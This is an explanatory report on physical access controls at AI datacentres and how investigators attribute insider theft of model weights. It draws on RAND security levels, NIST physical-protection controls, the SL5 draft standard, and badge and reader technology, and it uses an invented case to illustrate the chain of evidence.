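# Physical access controls and the attribution of insider theft at AI datacentres

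## What there is to steal, and what it takes to know who took it

A trained AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own computers. Companies therefore keep the weights of their most capable ("frontier") models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. The weights are mostly stored in datacentres, large buildings full of specialised processors, where technicians, guards, electricians and cleaners come and go every day. Physical access control means deciding which of these people may go through which doors, and recording when they do. Attribution means establishing who committed a theft, with a stated degree of confidence.

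Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. The report is based largely on interviews with experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Part of its case for guarding the weights is economic. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and someone who steals the finished weights avoids that expense. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and would need to know its architecture, which might be worked out from the weights. The thief also escapes the maker's supervision. In *Security*, a talk on protecting datacentres, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that whoever holds the weights can remove the company's safety training.

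### How big the weights are and where copies lie

Model weights commonly take up two bytes each, so a trillion of them take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one pocket-sized drive. A thief can shrink that to half a terabyte by rounding each weight to four bits, and the model still performs decently, so RAND advises defenders to plan for the smaller size.

The size of model weights helps protect them from theft over a network, but hardly at all from someone carrying them out of the building. RAND suggests capping how much data a server holding weights can send out, for instance at 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, half a terabyte would take 1.25 million hours, or more than 140 years, to send. The cap would not stop someone from leaving with the weights on a drive in their jacket.

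Weights are easier to guard than a laboratory's other secrets because they are a definite object. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that an outsider can pick up a valuable research idea from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a hidden recorder led to an OpenAI engineer's arrest in October 2026. Such a device could capture a research idea, but not half a terabyte of weights.

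The weights exist in many copies, though. The working copy lies on storage arrays, cabinets of drives that serve a whole cluster. During training, the system saves the weights repeatedly so that a crash does not lose weeks of work, and each of these checkpoints is a copy of an earlier state of the model. Backups add more copies. When the model runs, its weights also occupy the memory of the accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. RAND also warns of unplanned copies, such as checkpoints left over from training and a researcher's forgotten "temporary" duplicate. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops. An older case from another field illustrates the risk. Someone stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel.

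Decryption keys are also worth stealing. Encrypted weights are unreadable without the key, so a key a few dozen bytes long is as valuable as the terabytes it decrypts. RAND is particularly worried about "break glass" access, the right to fetch every key in an emergency, which operations staff or even the legal department may hold.

### What physical access adds when the weights are encrypted

A drive pulled from an encrypted array is useless by itself. But according to RAND's report, physical access controls still matter, because encryption alone does not stop an attacker who can touch the machine.

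Ordinary processors cannot compute with encrypted numbers, so the weights have to be readable somewhere, usually in the accelerator's memory. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping the weights and their key inside protected hardware while the model runs. But according to RAND, the versions available for AI chips in mid-2024 had no protection against physical attack.

The other reason is that someone who gets to a machine once can leave behind a device or program and wait for it to capture the password or key when a legitimate user next logs in. At the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, attackers posing as overnight janitors used devices that record keystrokes to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The visit may come weeks before the theft, so an investigator may need the door record from a night when nobody copied anything.

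### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone with authorised access to the site or its systems, and the word covers people with very different reach.

A researcher gets to the weights through an account and may never have seen the building. RAND's example of the insider threat is a senior member of the research team, who has far fewer resources than a criminal gang but a great deal of access. Among other measures, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with a cap on what comes out, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies.

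A datacentre technician is in the opposite position, able to handle the machines but usually without an account that decrypts anything. The job is to open racks and swap failed parts, so a technician filmed holding a drive beside an open cabinet appears to be doing routine work. Contractors such as electricians, cooling engineers and cleaners can reach whatever room they are working in, and RAND stresses that their work may be unrelated to the sensitive system. Guards may have the widest access. They walk through every room, often alone and at night, and some of them operate the site's doors and cameras, which gives them access to the evidence as well as the machines.

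A technician who can remove a drive and an administrator who can fetch the key could also work together to get both. One of RAND's stricter rules therefore bars pairs of people, as well as individuals, from entering unless someone else approves.

Outsiders can recruit insiders who had no plan to steal. RAND asked its experts how likely a criminal syndicate would be to get closer to an average technology company's weights through a single attempt at bribery or persuasion. Their answers averaged 60 to 80 percent, a rounded figure based on expert impressions rather than measurement. Companies appear to take the danger seriously. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes OpenAI training sessions that warn staff about strangers who offer money, listen in cafés or attempt seduction.

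### The chain from a copy to a name

In an invented example, a storage log records that at 02:14 on a Sunday the account of an engineer, Maria Koller, read a complete checkpoint from a workstation in cage B. Koller's card had opened the hall door at 01:52. A camera above the aisle shows one person in a dark jacket. The case against Koller has six links: the checkpoint was copied, an account made the copy, the account was used from a particular device, the device was in a particular place, a person was there, and that person was Koller.

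The copy may not have been a theft. Perhaps a backup job reads the same file every Sunday, and whoever set it up years ago used Koller's account. Or somebody may have stolen the weights from another checkpoint, for which nobody kept a log.

Even if the theft is real, the account identifies only a set of permissions. A colleague may have known the password or found the session unlocked. Nor does identifying the workstation show that anyone was sitting at it, because someone at home could have been controlling it over the network. The inventory lists the workstation in cage B, but a technician moved it to cage D in March, so the investigators have been watching footage of the wrong aisle.

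Although the card opened the door only once, two people may have walked in. The door system's clock could also be wrong. If it runs 25 minutes slow, Koller's card actually opened the hall at 02:17, three minutes after the copying began.

People most often take the last link, between the card and its owner, for granted. A badge record proves only that a card was at a reader, not that its owner was there. Koller may have lent hers, lost it on Friday or left it on a desk, and an overhead view of a dark jacket is not enough to identify her.

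If an investigator is 95 percent sure of each of the six links in the chain, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. That leaves roughly a one in four chance that at least one link is wrong. In that case, these records would not show that Koller is guilty, though Koller might still be guilty by another route.

### When the thief never enters the building

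Many thefts would involve no physical movement that access controls could trace. The best-known insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Thiergart's talk, apparently about the same case, describes an engineer who "walk[ed] out the front door" with over 500 documents. But according to the trial evidence summarised in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026), Ding used his ordinary credentials and approved tools to move more than 1,000 files to a personal cloud account. The files covered AI chips and computing infrastructure, not model weights.

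Datacentre badge logs and cameras cannot identify a person at a keyboard in another city, but investigators can still use them to check an explanation of the theft. If Koller's account was active on a terminal inside the hall while her card was opening doors at an office 300 kilometres away, somebody else was using the account or the card. If the system logs indicate that the copying was done from outside the building, the door records can help investigators check whether anyone had recently been near the machines and could have prepared them.

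The absence of a person's card from the door log is only weak evidence that they stayed out, because someone who slips in behind a colleague leaves no record either. The log can therefore rule someone out only to the extent that the site can show that every entry produces a record.

### RAND's attack categories and security levels

RAND's report lists 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. Unauthorised physical access is one category and contains seven entries:

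- reaching the sensitive machines directly
- leaving an infected device where staff will plug it in
- getting at staff devices elsewhere, such as at home or in a hotel
- defeating the electronic locks and cameras
- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- armed break-in
- military takeover

Bribery, extortion and planting job candidates fall under a separate category, human intelligence. A theft by a datacentre insider may well involve both categories, and RAND warns that strong defences against one category do not make up for a gap in defences against another.

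The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand a more capable class of attacker than the last. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main physical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Weights mainly in cloud datacentres with guards |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers | Entry for authorised people only; a log of visitors |
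| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space to the machines; regular sweeps for intruders and stray devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | No entry for one person or a pair without further approval; a paper and a digital record of every entry; no phones, laptops or USB sticks near the machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works on the system alone; frequent, rigorous inspection of equipment |

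Two boundaries in this table matter for insider theft. The first is above SL2, which leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, returned to the point in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, criticising Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. The second boundary, between SL3 and SL4, affects attribution. RAND wants a log of which account opened the weights and when from SL1 upwards, but it explicitly lists a complete record of who entered the protected area only at SL4. SL3 does import NIST SP 800-171, a general federal standard with its own physical-protection rules, but a company could still concentrate on the locks that SL3 describes and find after a theft that its entry records are incomplete.

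Estimates of the laboratories' security levels come from outsiders. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This is hard to reconcile with her remark about laptops, since SL2 already requires weights to stay on servers. By 2026 the estimates had risen somewhat. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the security of frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. The latest estimate is from the Financial Times, as reported by the Greek news site Newsit in *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at the third level or slightly below it. Anthropic conceded that it needs to invest more against advanced state attackers, and OpenAI pointed to its several layers of protection. Whether the companies are at SL3 or slightly below it matters a good deal for insider theft, because protection against insiders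 is part of what separates SL3 from SL2.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks SL3 into 262 specific controls, which its researchers think a company can put in place in six to twelve months. In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the highest level, impossible to achieve for the time being. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology would now be enough to reach it at purpose-built sites that only run finished models, if the operator accepts fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. A separate *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has begun to set out requirements for that level.

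### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights this way

No theft of frontier weights through physical access to a datacentre is publicly known. RAND counts one clear leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two, citing press reports on Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. It lists neither among its examples of physical attack. The closest case appears in TIME's *Exclusive Report* of April 2025, on a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Security officials and datacentre operators told Gladstone of one attack on a leading American company's AI datacentre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. In describing the attack, TIME does not name the company, mention weights or say whether anyone entered the building.

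Physical theft from datacentres does happen. In 2007 robbers overpowered a guard at a Chicago facility and stole servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. RAND also cites a collection of more than 20,000 reported American data breaches, almost 12 percent of which had a physical element. The lack of a known case involving frontier AI is therefore weak reassurance, especially since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

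## Choosing a specification for the building

A door log can rule someone out only if every entry leaves a record, which depends largely on choices a company makes before construction starts. The company has to tell its builder or landlord which doors, cameras and logs the site must have, usually by naming published standards in the contract. These standards differ widely in what they require, and most let whoever runs the building decide details that would matter to an investigator, such as how long to keep footage.

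The AI company often doesn't choose the building's specification. Under most business models, the operator is responsible for the perimeter, site and building, according to *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). A company that owns its datacentre sets the level of security based on its own risk assessment, while a tenant depends on what the operator offers. NPSA wants operators to disclose their security arrangements to customers during tendering, under a non-disclosure agreement. A laboratory renting space is best placed to ask about footage and door logs at that stage, because it can still go elsewhere.

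Dunton (2025), in *Securing Data Centers*, puts physical security at 5 percent or less of most construction budgets, and sometimes under 1 percent when major companies build at scale. Dunton runs a security firm and wrote for a trade association whose members sell security equipment, so both have a commercial interest in higher spending. Her examples of bad specifications are more informative than the figures. Designers copy requirements from warehouses, shops or older datacentres, with results such as a camera mounted 18 feet (5.5 metres) up a wall that the contract requires to recognise faces.

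### What NIST's catalogue asks for

Many security documents borrow from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue calls each safeguard a control and gives it a code. PE stands for physical and environmental protection, and a number in brackets marks an enhancement, an optional addition to a control. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security publishes a close adaptation for its own government. Four of the controls do most of the work at the door:

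- PE-2 calls for a list of people who may enter, credentials for them, regular review of the list and removal of anyone who no longer needs access.
- PE-3 calls for a check on each person's authorisation before entry, by guards or devices, and for access logs, visitor escorts and an inventory of keys and similar items.
- PE-6 calls for monitoring of physical access and for reviews of the logs, both routinely and after suspicious events.
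- PE-8 calls for visitor records, which typically include names, identification, arrival and departure times, and the person visited.

These controls leave many details to the operator, including which doors produce a log, how often someone reads it and how long visitor records are kept. The log may be a paper book at the guard's desk. Two datacentres can therefore both comply with PE-3 even if one records every entry to every machine hall and the other records only entries through the front door. After a theft at the second datacentre, the log would show only that a suspect was on site that night, as was everyone else on shift.

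The guidance on PE-6 is more practical and lists the patterns a reviewer should look for: entry outside normal hours, repeated visits to areas a person does not normally use, unusually long stays, and doors opened out of sequence. The last can expose tailgating, since a card that opens an inner door without having opened the outer one suggests its holder followed someone else in. A reviewer can spot this only if both doors keep a log.

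### The missing rule on footage

NIST sorts its controls into three sets, called baselines, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. Some enhancements are in none of the baselines, and NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* leaves organisations to decide whether they need them, a process called tailoring.

Recorded video, covered by enhancement PE-6(3), is one of these optional extras. myctrl.tools' *PE-6(3) Video Surveillance* reproduces NIST's wording. An organisation must record video, review it and keep it, but can choose which areas to film, how often to review the recordings and how long to keep them. The high baseline omits even this lenient rule. *PE*, an online rendering of that baseline, lists 25 physical and environmental controls, and PE-6(3) is not among them.

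The high baseline includes PE-6(1), which calls for intrusion alarms and surveillance equipment, and PE-6(4), which extends monitoring to rooms with a concentration of machines. A site could satisfy both by having a guard watch live camera feeds, without storing any video. PE-6(3) requires recordings for later use but does not require anyone to watch them live.

Suppose the site in the invented case of Maria Koller, whose account copied a checkpoint at 02:14, met NIST's high baseline exactly. That baseline is fairly strong on computer records. It adds to the lower baselines an audit trail with matching times across the whole system, storage of logs on separate machines, and a requirement to correlate those logs with physical monitoring. The investigators would probably have a reliable account of when Koller's card opened the hall and when her account read the file. They might have no footage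 of the aisle, so the evidence that Koller herself used the card could depend on what a guard remembered seeing on a screen.

The same baseline omits three other enhancements that matter for insider theft. PE-3(8) requires entry vestibules, and PE-2(3) restricts who may enter unescorted. PE-3(2) requires checks at the perimeter for stolen information or equipment, the obvious measure against someone leaving with a drive in a pocket. The baseline includes PE-16, which requires the operator to authorise and record components entering and leaving, but this mostly helps with equipment that people declare.

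Some governments treat video recording as more than an optional extra. myctrl.tools' *PE-6(3) Monitoring Physical Access*, a version of an older Canadian catalogue, labels the video enhancement "Secret (P1)", apparently marking it as a priority for systems that hold secret information. The organisation still chooses which areas to record and how long to keep the recordings.

How long a site keeps footage matters because months can pass between the preparation of a theft and its discovery. If a technician plants a keystroke recorder, an accomplice copies the weights six weeks later and the company notices ten weeks after that, the footage of the technician's visit is 16 weeks old. A site that keeps footage for 90 days (just under 13 weeks) has already deleted it. The door log may still exist, because text takes far less storage than video, but it can show only whose card was there.

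### Commercial certificates

A commercial datacentre will usually offer its customers a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An independent body certifies that the operator assesses and manages its risks. The standard lists controls for perimeters, entry and physical monitoring, but the operator can leave out any it has a reason not to need. A customer therefore has to read the operator's statement of which controls apply, because the certificate alone shows little about how the doors are secured.

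SOC 2 is an accountant's report on controls that the operator has largely designed itself. The accountant tests them against general criteria, one of which is that only authorised people can get into facilities and reach protected assets. The more useful version, Type 2, covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. If the operator promised to keep footage for 30 days, a good report can confirm that it did, but not that 30 days is long enough.

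The payment-card industry's standard, PCI DSS, is more specific. Under Requirement 9, operators must use cameras, door controls or both to monitor entry to and exit from sensitive areas that hold card data. They must also protect those devices from tampering and keep the resulting data for at least three months unless the law forbids it. An AI laboratory can copy this rule into its contract even if it handles no card data, but it should change the wording. A site with door controls and no cameras can comply with the rule as written, and three months would have been too short in the keystroke-recorder example.

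Two families of standards cover datacentre buildings. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22237-6 (2018) sets out requirements and recommendations for protecting each kind of space from unauthorised access through construction, organisation and technology. The European EN 50600 series takes the same approach. TIA-942, from an American telecommunications trade body, rates datacentres from 1 to 4, mostly on whether they can keep running through faults and maintenance. A high rating is therefore little evidence that a site is protected against theft.

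US intelligence agencies have their own directive, ICD 705, for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms that hold their most sensitive material. A detailed technical specification covers the construction of SCIFs. The table compares this specification with the other documents.

| Document | Doors and people | Cameras, alarms and footage | Who checks | Main choices left to the operator |
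|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, high baseline | Access list, checks at entry, logs, visitor records | Alarms and surveillance equipment; no recording rule | The responsible agency for US government systems; otherwise the organisation or its assessor | Which doors to log; review and retention periods |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Perimeters and entry controls | Physical monitoring | Independent certification body | Which controls apply, and how strong they are |
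| SOC 2 | Access for authorised people only | Whatever the operator's own controls include | Independent accountant | Most of the detail |
| PCI DSS, requirement 9 | Entry controls and visitor logs for areas with card data | Cameras, door controls or both; data kept for three months | Qualified assessor, or self-assessment for smaller firms | Cameras or door records; image quality |
| EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 | Protection set space by space | Security technology as part of that protection | Independent certifiers | Which spaces need more protection |
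| TIA-942 | Access control that rises with the rating | Surveillance that rises with the rating | Independent auditors | Which rating to build for |
| ICD 705 | Continuous enclosure with controlled entry | Intrusion sensors and timed alarm response | Government accrediting official | Little; the official approves the design |

A buyer cannot use any of these documents to determine whether a camera will produce a recognisable image of a face. A separate international standard covers video surveillance systems, and Euro Security's *IEC 62676-4:2025 Sets a New Benchmark for Video Surveillance Systems* reports that a 2025 edition has replaced the 2014 edition.

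### The SL5 draft and its Red Zones

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit group that includes Thiergart, has the most detailed building requirements written specifically for AI companies. The group wants frontier laboratories to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, so it keeps the NIST controls, fills in some of their blanks and adds guidance. A company has to read the two documents together.

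The draft divides a site into zones. A Red Zone is a hardened area where people may store or process protected information, and a Black Zone has no network path to that information. Any place with a connection to the protected network must be a Red Zone, including a researcher's office in San Francisco. Systems with direct access to the weights sit in a further enclave, and each enclave must fit within a single facility. These rules help investigators considerably, because anyone using the protected network has to be in a room with controlled doors and can't avoid leaving a physical record by copying the weights from a laptop at home.

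Red Zones follow the applicable parts of ICD 705. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and openings for pipes, cables and air ducts must not weaken it. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them. It also calls for sound insulation and for countermeasures against TEMPEST (eavesdropping on the faint electrical and radio signals that equipment gives off), including radio shielding and filtered power. The draft bans wireless devices, so all equipment must use cables.

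Sensors must cover every entry point in the perimeter and detect movement inside. The time allowed for responding to an alarm is based on how secret papers are stored, with 5 minutes if they are in the open in the room and 15 minutes if they are locked in approved containers. The facility chapter does not adapt these limits to a datacentre. A running cluster holds readable weights in its accelerators' memory, which seems closer to papers on a desk than to papers in a safe, so 5 minutes would be the natural reading. A fast response helps against burglars and staff who enter an empty zone without authorisation, but not against someone who works there during a normal shift, because they set off no alarm.

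Three physical-protection controls complete the building requirements:

- PE-2(3) lets people enter a Red Zone unescorted only if they hold SenL-5, the top level of the group's own vetting scheme. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a continuous escort from a SenL-5 holder, and the site must log all their activities.
- PE-3(8) requires an entry vestibule at every Red Zone entry and exit, the measure that the high baseline leaves optional.
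- PE-19(1) requires the shielding and power filtering against TEMPEST eavesdropping.

The rule on exits is easy to overlook. Many ordinary buildings record people coming in but let them leave by pushing a bar or pressing a button, so their logs cannot show whether someone who entered at 01:52 was still there at 02:14. The draft assigns vestibules to both entry and exit, but its guidance on sensors and multi-factor checks mentions only entry points. A buyer who wants a record of departures should ask for one explicitly.

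The vetting rule could also change who appears in the log. An electrician with a badge might ordinarily enter alone, but in a Red Zone a named escort comes too, and the site records what they do. If something goes wrong during the visit, the escort is a witness but also a possible suspect.

### What the draft leaves out

The March 2026 draft sets no rule for image quality or how long footage must be kept, either in its facility chapter or in its three physical-protection controls. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) lists an update dated 4 June 2026, but the version number is still 0.1. The updated facility chapter, *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* (SL5 Task Force), repeats the March wording and adds nothing on cameras.

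The draft's 43 controls, in 10 families, cover measures that take years to arrange, such as construction, custom chips and vetted staff. A company can buy cameras and storage in months, so the omission does not mean that the group considers footage unimportant. The group says a full standard will also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and it plans to map these in later versions.

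Leaving cameras until later still adds cost. Dunton lists misplaced cable routes and equipment rooms among the common and expensive mistakes in datacentre security. The problem would probably be worse inside a Red Zone, because each new cable through the wall makes another opening in a perimeter that is supposed to have no gaps. A company building to the SL5 draft should therefore decide where its cameras go while it can still move the walls, even though the draft does not require this.

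The other gap is that the SL5 draft has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the Red Zone, whereas a government official accredits a SCIF. The group lists as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Self-certification also matters for attribution, because the person who certifies that the doors record everyone may later have to use those records to investigate a colleague, or may be a suspect.

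### Fitting general standards to AI sites

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines how well existing standards suit datacentres that train frontier models and have one owner and one tenant. It finds that the common standards were not designed for this use. They have no category for weights and checkpoints as critical assets and no shared vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights. Ordinary network monitoring may also not keep up with the enormous amounts of data that training clusters move internally.

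A company that cannot inspect all the traffic inside its cluster may learn little from the network about a copy made at a machine in the hall, so it has to rely more on door records and camera footage for evidence. The foundation's main complaint about physical security is that datacentre standards rarely require enough protection against stray signals, except in classified settings.

Until someone writes a standard for AI datacentres, the foundation advises operators to start from NIST's high baseline and document what needs adapting. This is sensible, because the baseline is broad and familiar to auditors. But an operator who follows the advice literally will have no requirement for recorded video, because the baseline does not include one and the foundation's near-term recommendations do not mention footage. The overlay method the foundation favours can easily fix this, since the operator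 only has to add the existing PE-6(3) and fill in its three blanks.

RAND's 2026 design for secure inference datacentres, which would run finished models with fixed software, instead splits the system into strictly separate parts. These are connected by data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. RAND wants mathematical proof (formal methods) that the most critical components behave as specified. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and urges builders to begin detailed designs and prototypes.

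The restrictions would make a theft easier to investigate, because a site whose software never changes needs fewer engineers inside, and limits on physical access shorten the list of suspects before a theft happens. A training site can hardly adopt the same restrictions, because researchers constantly change the code and technicians replace parts every day. RAND's design therefore suggests keeping finished weights in a separate, quieter building where possible. This would not protect the checkpoints that accumulate during training.

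### What laboratories and governments commit to

RAND's security levels set fairly loose requirements for a laboratory's buildings. A laboratory that promises SL2, the level Google DeepMind planned for some dangerous models, does not commit to a particular number of doors or days of footage.

Security staff from several laboratories have helped with stricter requirements. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, among others. According to the acknowledgments, being listed does not imply endorsement of everything in the document. Their participation shows that the companies are interested in SL5, but it does not commit either company to building a Red Zone.

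General advice for AI developers covers this subject briefly, without the detail a builder would need to price a door. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes one control for physical infrastructure, which calls for badge and biometric systems, guards and surveillance. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) sets out twelve principles, such as using several layers of protection and giving each person only the access they need, but it has no figures for cameras or retention periods. The association, which also published Dunton's paper, says more detailed best practices will follow.

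Governments set more exact rules for protecting their own secrets. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires anyone who is not on the unescorted access list to have an escort and be entered in the visitor log when entering a Top Secret area. The GCSB explains that an agency should have a record of visitors in case it later has to investigate an incident. Few rules in this field are so openly about attribution. But this rule binds government agencies, as SP 800-53 binds American ones, and such rules apply to a private laboratory guarding its own weights only if a contract or law extends them.

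### Whether a SCIF is worth the cost

The best argument for building to SCIF standards is that it makes the door record more complete. A continuous enclosure with a few vestibules leaves no loading bay, ceiling void or propped-open fire door through which someone could enter unrecorded. Investigators could then treat the absence of a person's card from the record as fairly good evidence that the person stayed out, which they cannot do in an ordinary datacentre.

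The case for a SCIF is weaker when the thief works in the building, because thick walls and radio shielding do not help to tell one cleared technician from another. A SCIF relies on vetting and supervision to deal with insiders. The SL5 group doubts that private vetting is good enough against states, and asks whether companies will need government help to check their staff. If vetting fails, a company with strong walls but no camera footage may know who was in the building without being able to tell which of them opened the rack.

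SCIF construction also costs money, but the SL5 facility chapter does not estimate how much. In an invented example, a company spends $10 billion building a campus, including $100 million (1 percent) on physical security. Building to SCIF standard triples the security spending, adding $200 million. The campus will house $30 billion of accelerators that lose their value evenly over five years, or about $115 million a week. A two-week delay in opening would therefore cost about $230 million, more than the extra construction.

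Delay is therefore likely to be the stronger objection, and it depends heavily on when the company decides. Dunton describes campuses that open in overlapping phases, with one hall running while builders are still at work next door. Closing a running hall to rebuild and shield its walls would be extremely disruptive. Including the enclosure from the start need not delay the opening if it is built while power and cooling are being installed, although it is hard to certify a hall as sealed while construction crews are working behind its wall. The Security Industry Association wants security staff involved before a company buys land or signs a lease, which seems almost necessary for a Red Zone.

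The site also costs more to run. Replacing a failed accelerator now takes two cleared people, or one technician and a suitable escort, when one technician could have done it alone. Such failures are frequent in a cluster with tens of thousands of parts. Companies could reduce the burden by grouping repairs into scheduled visits, which would also leave fewer entries to examine after a theft.

The SL5 draft does not require all of ICD 705. The applicable subset depends on whether a company mainly wants to protect weights and keys or also wants to guard against sabotage and the theft of research ideas. Soundproofing mostly protects conversations, so a hall where nobody discusses algorithms could probably do without it. Radio shielding makes sense against a state that might try to pick up keys from stray signals, but it does little to stop someone carrying out a drive hidden in a jacket. For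 insider theft, the enclosure, the vestibules in both directions and the provision for cameras are the parts to build first, because they are hard to add later and they produce or protect the records that an investigation needs.

### Putting the missing rules in the contract

A company that cannot build a SCIF can still close much of the gap in its written specification. It can take the high baseline and add PE-6(3), requiring cameras to film every machine hall, storage room and exit, and footage to be kept for longer than the company expects to take to discover a theft. It can also add vestibules and perimeter checks from the same catalogue, and require door logs that record departures as well as arrivals.

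Builders may not install what the contract specifies. Dunton reports that detailed specifications often run to more than 70 pages, with exact model numbers, yet the owner may not see what subcontractors actually order. Cheaper substitutes go unnoticed until something fails, and some operators find missing or badly installed components only after the warranty has run out. Equipment can also meet its specification and still be useless, such as a camera that has the right resolution but is incompatible with the site's video system.

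Her remedy is to specify results and pay only after a witnessed test. If a contract calls for "high-resolution cameras throughout", the parties may end up arguing about what counts as high resolution. The contract can instead require the operator to retrieve footage from any chosen moment in the past six months within an hour. The footage must show a recognisable face at the door and a time that matches the door log. The customer's staff can check this in an afternoon, before they move any model weights into the building.

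## Controlling and recording entry with badges, biometrics and doors

A door log combines signals from several pieces of equipment, each of which detects only part of what happens when somebody walks through. NPSA's *Introduction to Automatic Access Control Systems* treats leaving as part of access control, but many buildings still control only entry.

### One entry, step by step

In the invented case, Maria Koller's card opened the hall door at 01:52. The reader beside the door powered the card by radio, received its identifying number and sent this by cable to the controller, a small computer that serves one or more doors. The controller looked up the number in its own copy of the site's permissions, which it downloads from a central database so that the doors keep working when the network fails. The card was allowed to open this door on a Sunday night, so the controller released the lock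 for a few seconds. A magnetic sensor in the frame registered the door opening and closing.

| Part | What it can add to the log | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Its number | Who is holding it |
| Reader | Tampering, faults or a lost connection, if the cable carries messages both ways | Anyone who presents no card |
| Controller | Time, door, card number, and whether it granted or refused entry | Whether the cardholder then went in |
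| Database | The cardholder's name; changes to permissions | Whether the card was still with its owner |
| Lock | Its release, and sometimes the position of the bolt | Who pushed the door |
| Door sensor | Door opened, forced or held open | How many people went through, and in which direction |

Some systems log that the controller granted entry but not whether the door then opened. If Koller presented her card, took a phone call and walked away, such a log would seem to place her in the hall. A door sensor would show that the door stayed shut. When a door does open, the sensor can also show how long it was open. If people usually take five seconds to go through and the door was open for 40, the footage is worth checking for a second person.

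The controller handles only numbers, so the name in a log usually comes from the database. In some systems, the software looks up the card's current holder when someone prints a report. If Koller received a card in April that had belonged to a contractor, a report printed in May might list the contractor's March visits under her name. Investigators should ask for the raw card numbers and a history of who held each card.

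The controller usually timestamps each event with its own clock, which may be wrong. If it loses its connection, it stores events and uploads them later, but it may overwrite the oldest ones if its memory fills up. A gap in a door's log could therefore mean that nobody used the door or that events were overwritten.

If a button or motion detector releases the lock from the inside, the door's log has no trace of Koller's card after 01:52.

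### The cable behind the reader

Many sites connect readers to controllers with Wiegand, a decades-old interface. Axis, which sells access control equipment, says in *Why choose OSDP over Wiegand in access control* that Wiegand sends card data unencrypted. It also carries messages in only one direction, as NIST's *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access* point out, so the controller can't send queries to the reader or the card. Someone with access to the wiring could make the log show an ordinary entry by a person who was never there.

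The usual replacement is the Open Supervised Device Protocol (OSDP), an international standard since 2020. As the Security Industry Association's *Open Supervised Device Protocol (OSDP)* explains, it carries messages both ways and monitors the wiring constantly, so disconnecting a reader can trigger an alarm. Its Secure Channel option encrypts the traffic with the AES-128 cipher. iTeh Standards' *IEC 60839-11-5:2020* adds that the secure channel authenticates messages, which lets the receiving device detect forged or altered ones. For attribution, authentication matters more than secrecy, because investigators need to know that the number in the log came from the reader.

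A device sold as OSDP may have no encryption. IT Brew's *The new standard for door access control might not be all it's* (2023) reports that researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox advise setting controllers to reject every unencrypted reader. A buyer should write that setting into the contract and have someone check it on each controller, because a door opens and closes normally even with encryption switched off. NPSA's *User Guide on Token and Reader Procurement* lists protecting the user's ID in transit as the first of its five principles for buyers.

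### What a card proves

The simplest cards transmit only a number. A common older 26-bit format uses 8 bits for the site, 16 for the card and 2 for detecting transmission errors. That allows 256 site codes with 65,536 cards each, far too few to give every card in the world its own number. NIST warns that two sites can issue cards with identical numbers. Similarly, if an old system stores only part of a newer card's longer number, several people may share one identity in the log.

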